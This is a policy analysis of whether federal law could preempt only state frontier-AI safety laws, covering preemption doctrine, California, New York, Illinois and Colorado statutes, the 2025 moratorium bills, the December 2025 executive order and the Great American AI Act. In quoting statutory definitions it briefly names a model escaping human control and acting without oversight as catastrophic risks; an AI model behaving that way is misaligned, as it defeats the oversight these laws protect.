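# Frontier-only or broad preemption of state AI laws, and what a deal would cost AI safety advocates among their allies

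## What is preemption, and which state AI laws could it remove?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and it shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco. Since 2025, President Donald Trump and members of Congress have tried several times to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an early attempt, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Narrower proposals followed. Meanwhile, states have kept passing AI laws, on subjects ranging from biological weapons to chatbots for children. Some people who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI would give up the state laws on that subject in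 return for a strong federal one. Whether they could do so without also giving up laws that other groups care about depends partly on how preemption works.

### How federal law displaces state law

*Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), explains that federal law can displace state law expressly or by implication. Congress preempts state law expressly by including a clause in the statute. Courts infer preemption when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, when a company cannot obey both, or when a state law obstructs a federal goal. A narrow clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not reach.

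States also cannot count on judges to resolve doubts in their favour. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. But a 2016 Supreme Court decision suggested that this presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it does.

A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the federal health-privacy rules as an example of a floor and the cigarette-labelling statute as an example of a ceiling. Suppose Congress required AI companies to publish safety plans, and nothing else. A state could still require outside audits if that rule were a floor, but a ceiling would override any such requirement.

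The usual defence of ceilings is that companies can plan around a single rule. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, answers that a ceiling puts every decision in one institution, so that a poor or outdated choice stays in place with nobody else able to correct it. There are arrangements in between. When Congress overrode state rules on nutrition labels, it let the states enforce the federal standard but not change it, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

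Which state laws a preemption clause removes depends heavily on a few words in it. "Related to" is among the broadest phrases. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court held that this barred states from enforcing guidelines on airline fare advertising, even though such guidelines look much like ordinary consumer protection. "Covering" is narrower. The Court applied a railroad statute that uses that word to a collision at a level crossing. Federal speed limits preempted the claim that the train was going too fast, but the claim about inadequate warning devices survived because federal rules did not substantially subsume that subject.

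A third formula bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which removes state rules even where a company could comply with both. Congress can also add a carve-out, a clause that exempts a class of state laws. A common carve-out protects laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone and do not single out AI.

The Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* warns that several child-safety and privacy bills in Congress use the phrase "relates to" in their preemption clauses, and so could override state protections stronger than their own. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has narrower wording that covers state laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models.

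Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it removed state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins found this pattern across a century of new technologies, and also found that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area. Even the airline statute, which cut both federal and state regulation, left most state aviation law in place. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) lists state rules that remained in force, including those on airport zoning, pilot licences and liability for damaged luggage.

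### The state laws at stake

In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, according to a New York University count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Most were narrow. The ones that matter for preemption fall into four groups by subject.

**Frontier safety.** California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is typical. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single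 incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who disclose dangers. SB 53 does not set a safety level that models must meet before release.

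The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois entries below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

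| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
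| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company that meets the shortest deadline meets all three, though it must still deal with three agencies. Under both the California and New York statutes, if Congress or a federal agency creates an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, the state office may designate it, and developers can then satisfy the state duty by complying with the federal rule. So both legislatures have already accepted that an equivalent federal rule can substitute for their own on incident reporting. California's SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

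**Child safety and chatbots.** In 2024, twenty-two states passed laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent. Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run these chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software. In Florida, a bill championed by Governor Ron DeSantis would have required companies to get a parent's consent before letting a minor use a companion chatbot. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have restricted how chatbots deal with children, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

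**Consumer protection and transparency.** California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post documentation about their training data. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no size threshold, so it applies to small developers as well as frontier ones. Other laws in this group protect people who see or hear AI-generated content. For example, seventeen states passed laws in 2024 that restrict AI in political advertising or require its disclosure.

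The effect of frontier-only preemption on AB 2013 depends on whether "frontier" limits the companies covered or the subject. If the clause exempted frontier developers from all state AI rules, the largest companies would no longer have to comply with AB 2013. The law would still apply in full if the clause removed only state rules on catastrophic risk.

**Algorithmic discrimination.** Colorado's 2024 law was the broadest state AI statute, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care to assess their systems for bias and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations. On 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, he signed its replacement, SB 189. The new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado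 pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people affected by automated decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires a company that uses such a system in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters to tell people so. Anyone who receives an unfavorable decision can get a plain explanation within 30 days, correct false data and ask for a human to review the outcome. SB 189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

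The state attorney general enforces most of these laws. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the frontier safety laws in California and Illinois, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue. Colorado's attorney general enforces SB 189 as part of the state's consumer-protection act and must also write some of its rules. SB 243 is an exception because people injured by a violation can bring their own lawsuits. Preempting one of these laws would therefore usually take power away from a state's attorney general.

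### Who wants what

Safety advocates, the groups and people whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, have worked largely through the states. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists among the bill's sponsors Encode, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which is better known for its economic policy work. The advocates' gains have been modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared state bills with international rules and found that the heavier proposals failed, while lighter ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A federal law could offer more. For example, the Great American AI Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire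 a licensed outside auditor every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and neither California nor New York requires an audit.

Harms-focused groups are concerned with discrimination and other harm that AI is already doing to children, consumers and workers. They most want to keep state laws on chatbots, consumer protection and bias. Some support federal action. The Family Online Safety Institute would prefer strong national protections and concedes that companies would find it hard to run a separate parental-consent system in each state, but it wants states to be free to act as long as Congress does not. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), the think tank Center for American Progress likewise favours a federal minimum that states can add to.

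The companies and officials on the other side want preemption. Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium the following month. Supporters argue that conflicting rules slow American companies in a race with China, and that a few large states should not set policy for the whole country. Some are accelerationists, who favour fast AI development and few rules of any kind. S&P Global (2025) reported an industry association's estimate that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion, but that estimate is of little use for judging narrower preemption. The companies disagree about how far preemption should go. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, wants the statute to require courts to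 read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the states' favour, a presumption that judges now apply unevenly.

The complaint about a patchwork of state rules has shifted since September 2025, when Fu and Phillips-Robins found little conflict among state laws and Colorado was the only state with broad duties on developers. Colorado has since retreated from those duties, and the number of states with frontier safety laws has risen from none to three. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier safety, because companies sell the same models across the country and the federal government has expertise on weapons and national security that states lack. They think states are often better placed to regulate the use of AI in housing, insurance or schools.

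That makes a trade over frontier safety alone seem natural. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, describes one in which Congress would enact transparency rules and whistleblower protections for frontier developers and displace only the equivalent state laws, an approach called one-to-one preemption. He also discusses a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball to create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' and, in exchange, preempt for three years state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Under Ball's proposal, safety advocates would get a federal law, while harms-focused groups would bear much of the loss.

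Could safety advocates instead accept a clause that gives up their own state laws and leaves those of their allies in force?

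## How far did the bills and orders of 2025 and 2026 reach?

Congress and the White House both began with preemption that went beyond frontier AI. The first proposal, in May 2025, covered almost every state law written for AI. Later versions changed how long the ban lasted, how it would bind the states and which laws were exempt. Republican leaders soon proposed exceptions for laws protecting children and recording artists, but none for laws on frontier safety or algorithmic discrimination.

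### The moratorium bills of 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill. It barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", according to the text in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. That would include credit scores and programs that rank job applicants, even if few people would call the software AI. The moratorium also covered laws that states had not yet passed, such as SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025.

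The exceptions were narrow. States could keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI. They could also apply a generally applicable law to AI if it treated AI like other systems that do comparable work. This second exception was doubtful, because the bill joined the conditions with "and". Under a literal reading, a general consumer-protection statute would have qualified only if its main purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy.

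Before the House vote, the drafters added an exception for state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. This would have exempted criminal bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but not laws that rely on civil penalties or private lawsuits, such as the frontier safety laws and California's chatbot law, SB 243.

The bill offered states nothing in return for the moratorium. It gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems and created no federal rules for AI companies. The House passed it by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Within two weeks, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state lawmakers had signed a letter against the moratorium.

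The Senate could not easily pass the same text. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars any provision from such a bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The Center for American Progress thought a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive the rule.

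Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, instead tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. His version of 5 June kept the ten-year term and the House's operative words, according to the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Under his version, a state that enforced its AI laws could receive no further BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back grants it had already made. The department had by then committed that money to the states, and some of it was already spent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

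In return, Cruz offered the states $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure, Roll Call (2025) reported. His text left out the House exception for criminal penalties, but it protected generally applicable laws more fully, including "a body of common law" (judge-made rules on matters such as negligence).

By late June the Senate Commerce Committee had renamed the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted a version that applied to states wanting a share of the new $500 million, News From The States reported. The committee's leaders then disagreed about what the bill did. Cruz described the programme as optional, and the committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said it would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws such as consumer protection laws.

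Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, maintained that the whole $42.45 billion could still depend on compliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). She argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve each state's broadband plan and could refuse any plan that did not include the new money, which required states to accept the moratorium.

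### Why critics said the child-safety carve-outs would fail

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had been a leading Republican critic of the moratorium, announced a compromise with Cruz on 29 June (Insurance Journal, 2025). It cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It still offered the states $500 million.

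The doubt came from a condition at the end of the list. The clause protected laws "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models and systems, so as "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably cancelled the exceptions.

They tested the clause on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from imitations of their voices and was one of the laws Blackburn most wanted to save. The clause treated such laws as examples of "generally applicable" law, but the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. A court could easily find that burden disproportionate. The same reasoning would apply to a child-safety law written for chatbots.

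The condition could also be read as applying only to the last item on the list, the common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely. A comma separates the condition from the list, which suggests that it applies to every item. Common law is also general by nature and would rarely burden AI more than anything else, so a condition that applied only to common law would have had little effect.

The wording also did not say what a burden had to be disproportionate to, so courts would have had to decide. A law written for AI would fail almost by definition if they compared its burden with the burden on other technologies, but a ban on AI-generated abuse images might pass easily if they compared its burden with the harm it prevents. Arnold and Bullock expected many cases, because any company facing enforcement of a state law could probably sue to stop it. They also noticed that the compromise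 could save fewer laws than the text it replaced, which had exempted laws of general applicability without a burden test. Under the new wording, general laws on data protection or facial recognition might fail that test.

Critics from very different camps made the same objection to the carve-outs. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told Senate leaders that many recent child-safety laws "burden AI systems by design", because states had passed them in response to AI and algorithms. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic risk, signed alongside Common Sense Media, the NAACP and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the carve-outs "meaningless" in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). The conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized"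 loophole, in remarks that Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee circulated.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists the laws that Cantwell's staff expected the amendment to block. Some examples follow closely from the amendment's text. A law that makes a company disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot applies only to AI, and so does California's training-data law, AB 2013. Other examples show how broad the definitions were. Arkansas has restricted automated telemarketing calls since 1981, and Cantwell argued that the amendment would block its law because it treats automatic diallers differently from human callers. Her claim that the amendment would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies is harder to assess. A recommendation algorithm fits the definition of an automated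 decision system, but each company would still have had to persuade a judge that the burden was undue.

Supporters thought the compromise answered the main complaints. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the named exceptions as real concessions to Blackburn. Business groups cared more about the pause itself. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". The National Retail Federation wanted existing state laws suspended as well as future ones.

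The coalition doubted that the bill would achieve this. Because all the states would share only $500 million, it expected those with large budgets and existing AI laws to refuse the money, which would leave the patchwork in place. That expectation is hard to reconcile with Cantwell's fear that Lutnick could force every state to accept. If the pause was truly optional, California could have kept its laws by giving up a small grant.

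The Senate removed the whole moratorium provision by 99 votes to 1 a few days later. That vote is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a frontier-only clause, because no version before the Senate was limited to frontier safety or offered federal rules in return.

### The attempt through the defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress rarely fails to pass. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were seeking support for adding preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump backed the idea the next day and said he would also accept a separate bill.

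The leaders had not released a text when Scalise spoke, so the plan's duration, its exceptions and any federal rules offered in return were unknown. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the plan a "poison pill" anyway. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology pointed out that it had nothing to do with defence. The plan also failed. The following spring, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described attempts to preempt state AI laws through legislation as unsuccessful so far.

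### What the December 2025 order directs

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and the powers of federal agencies. Its stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has two parts that are easy to confuse. Sections 3 to 7 direct agencies to act against state laws now:

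- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it must include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- Commerce must deny certain BEAD funds to states on that list, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.
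- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

Section 8 directs two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The administration may exempt other topics later.

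The child-safety exemption therefore covers only the recommendation to Congress. Sections 3 to 7 do not stop the Task Force from suing over a chatbot law or Commerce from listing one. ABC News reported that the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but that assurance does not appear in those sections. Before Commerce's deadline, JD Supra's *March 2026* listed possible targets, including the New York RAISE Act, AB 2013 and state laws on deepfakes, chatbot disclosure and automated hiring decisions.

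The same briefing put the BEAD money at stake, which is for purposes other than building networks, at about $21 billion. That is more than forty times the $500 million in the compromise the Senate had rejected. The order offered the states nothing new in exchange and set no end date.

The FCC standard comes closest to a trade over frontier safety because it would replace state rules with a federal one on reporting and disclosure, which are also the core of California's and New York's frontier laws. But the instruction to the FCC covers "AI models" of every kind, so the standard could also displace consumer transparency laws such as AB 2013. The FCC's deadline runs from the publication of Commerce's list, which was late.

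### What the administration has done with the order

The Justice Department set up the Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce's list and the FTC's statement, both due on 11 March, had not appeared by 24 April. In mid-June the Associated Press still found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state.

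The first court case concerned Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Musk's xAI had sued to block the law, and in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the case. In its announcement, the department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument did not rely on preemption, so a court that agreed could strike down the law even if no federal AI rule existed.

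No court ruled on that argument before Colorado changed its law. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend deadlines because legislators might soon replace the statute. A magistrate judge then barred enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, less than three weeks later. Because the parties agreed to the pause, it offers little guidance on whether other state laws would survive a similar challenge.

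The FTC's proposed statement followed in the summer, with comments due by 31 July (Arnold & Porter, 2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the statement again addressed the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed.

The FTC's theory is a form of implied preemption, and PPC Land set out the steps. A state ban on algorithmic discrimination might lead a developer to distort accurate outputs to make results more even across groups. If the developer does this without telling customers while advertising the system as accurate, it deceives them and breaks federal law. A state cannot require a company to break federal law, so the state rule must give way. The weak point is the assumption that the developer hides the adjustment, since a developer that disclosed it could apparently obey both laws.

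The second case extended beyond discrimination to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. In July 2026 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). That filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect consumers and children, although the Minnesota law is not limited to images of children.

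On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, which wants to protect the public from sexualised images. The decision rested mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. It did not address whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

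In both cases, the federal government challenged the kinds of law that harms-focused groups most want to keep, and neither involved a frontier safety law.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, two days after Blackburn published her draft bill, the White House released four pages of recommendations for federal AI legislation. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* interprets them as partly an attempt to counter her bill.

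The framework called for Congress to preempt state laws that "govern areas better suited to the Federal Government" or that work against American dominance in AI. As a proposal for permanent law, it gave no duration for the preemption. It also recommended relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than creating any new federal AI regulator.

In return, the framework offered federal protections on other subjects. AI services would have to check users' ages by "commercially reasonable" means and include features that reduce minors' risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also protect people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, and data-centre companies would pay for their extra energy. Transformer judged the child-safety proposals less strict than some state laws, and the framework warned against standards that would lead to "excessive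 litigation".

The framework did not address catastrophic risk or propose the safety reporting that California and New York require of frontier developers. It addressed discrimination only where it involved speech or political viewpoint. Safety advocates would have lost state laws without gaining a federal one. Transformer described the framework as an effort to split the loose coalition worried about AI by offering something to Republican voters concerned about children and energy prices, but little to Democrats or safety advocates.

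Blackburn's draft offered safety advocates more. It included proposals on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and reporting requirements for developing frontier models. It would also have phased out Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Transformer's account does not cover which state laws the draft would have displaced.

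Republican House leaders endorsed the White House framework the day it came out, and Transformer's sources expected Cruz to lead work on a matching bill. Blackburn said she looked forward to helping turn the president's agenda into law. By mid-June, the Great American AI Act was already drawing criticism from both parties, and the Associated Press described Congress as stalled.

### Which state laws each text reached

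In the table, "reached" means that the wording of the bill or order covers typical laws in the group. The order has two rows because its exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress.

| Text | Frontier safety | Child safety and chatbots | Consumer protection and transparency | Algorithmic discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Reached | Reached, except criminal provisions | Reached | Reached |
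| Cruz's broadband version, June 2025 | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Blackburn–Cruz revision, June 2025 | Reached | Unclear | Reached if specific to AI; otherwise unclear | Reached |
| Defence bill attempt, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| December 2025 order, actions now | Reached | Unclear | Reached | Reached |
| December 2025 order, recommendation to Congress | Reached | Spared | Reached | Reached |
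| White House framework, March 2026 | Reached | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Some of these entries involve judgement. The order's actions apply to laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy, and officials decide which ones do. The framework's test is just as loose, but frontier safety fits the phrase "better suited to the Federal Government" more naturally than the other three groups do.

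None of the texts with known terms was frontier-only, meaning limited to frontier developers or to catastrophic risk. The only group of laws any of them spared was child safety laws, and only the order's recommendation to Congress did so without a burden test. Blackburn's draft is the only one that might be frontier-only, because it included federal reporting rules for frontier developers and its effect on state law remains unclear.

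## Can a clause be written that removes only frontier safety laws?

Congress could write a clause that removes only frontier safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes close. Their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, better illustrates the difficulties, because lawyers have argued in detail over whether it would also remove state laws on chatbots, automated decisions and training data. Which laws a clause removes depends on whether it bars states from regulating particular companies, activities or risks.

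### Limits by company and by subject

"Frontier-only" preemption can be limited by company, which stops states from applying their AI rules to frontier developers, or by subject, which stops states from regulating catastrophic risk. Either limit would remove SB 53, but their effects on other state laws would be very different.

The companies that train the most capable models also run chatbots that children use. If Congress exempted those companies from all state AI rules, OpenAI could ignore a state law on how ChatGPT talks to minors, while a start-up with a few thousand users would still have to obey it. The exemption would also cover products unrelated to frontier models. If Google sold a small program that ranks job applicants, for example, states could not apply their AI hiring rules to it. Limiting the exemption to frontier models would let states regulate the hiring program, but many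 chatbots would still be exempt because developers often run them on their most capable models.

A preemption clause limited by subject would leave child-safety laws alone if Congress defined the subject tightly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk clearly excludes a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the Great American AI Act's definition omits the states' requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The definition also includes theft by false pretences when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a preemption clause used this definition, an AI agent that cheated thousands of people out of a total of $1 billion might count as a catastrophic risk, and the clause might then preempt a state law against AI fraud.

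Even a preemption clause limited to a narrow subject can bar states from requiring more than federal law does, and so remove more than Congress replaces. If federal law required only published safety plans, a state could no longer require a shutdown mechanism under such a clause. One-to-one preemption avoids this by removing a state duty only where the same federal law imposes an equivalent one.

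### What the Great American AI Act would require

The duties in the discussion draft are plainly about frontier safety. Like SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million in yearly revenue. It adds a $50 million revenue threshold, below which a company that trains such a model does not count as a frontier developer.

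The publishing and reporting duties also follow SB 53 closely, including its 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers would report those incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Large developers' safety plans would have to cover models they use only internally.

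The draft's audits would go further than any state law requires. An auditor licensed by CAISI would check whether a large developer was following the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and audit reports. They could also sue for these penalties, unless the federal attorney general was already suing the same company over the same violation.

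Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the federal draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet introduced, mainly because federal agencies could write detailed rules. California has no realistic way to reject a vague safety plan, and Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general one. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these plans. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state won't license them. Bullock expects those auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the federal draft, CAISI could refuse or revoke an auditor's licence, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

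Bullock also found two serious gaps. The draft does not clearly require a developer to do anything if an auditor finds its safeguards inadequate. And it protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law, so an employee who disclosed a grave danger that broke no federal law would get no federal protection. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix both.

### What the preemption clause covers

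In return for these duties, states could not keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it. The definition lists three activities:

- setting the objectives for training or fine-tuning
- training the model, fine-tuning it or otherwise substantially changing its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs)
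- testing the model and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for deployment

To "deploy" a model is to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software.

Two exemptions matter most. The first protects generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as lawsuits over defective products. The second protects state laws that apply to activities "upon or after" deployment, including the offering or use of any product built on a model.

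A law written for chatbots singles out AI, so it would probably have to rely on the second exemption. Courts might interpret the first exemption, for "generally applicable" laws, in a way that Congress did not expect. Just Security pointed out that the phrase is a new standard in preemption law, presumably borrowed from constitutional doctrines such as those on religious freedom.

The clause is therefore limited by activity, but not to frontier developers or catastrophic risk, and the word "any" makes it much broader than the duties that come with it. McGuireWoods told companies in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that the requirements would not apply to most businesses that merely use AI. But states could not regulate how even a small company trains a small model, and no federal rule would replace theirs. The same would be true of a well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model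 before reaching $50 million in revenue.

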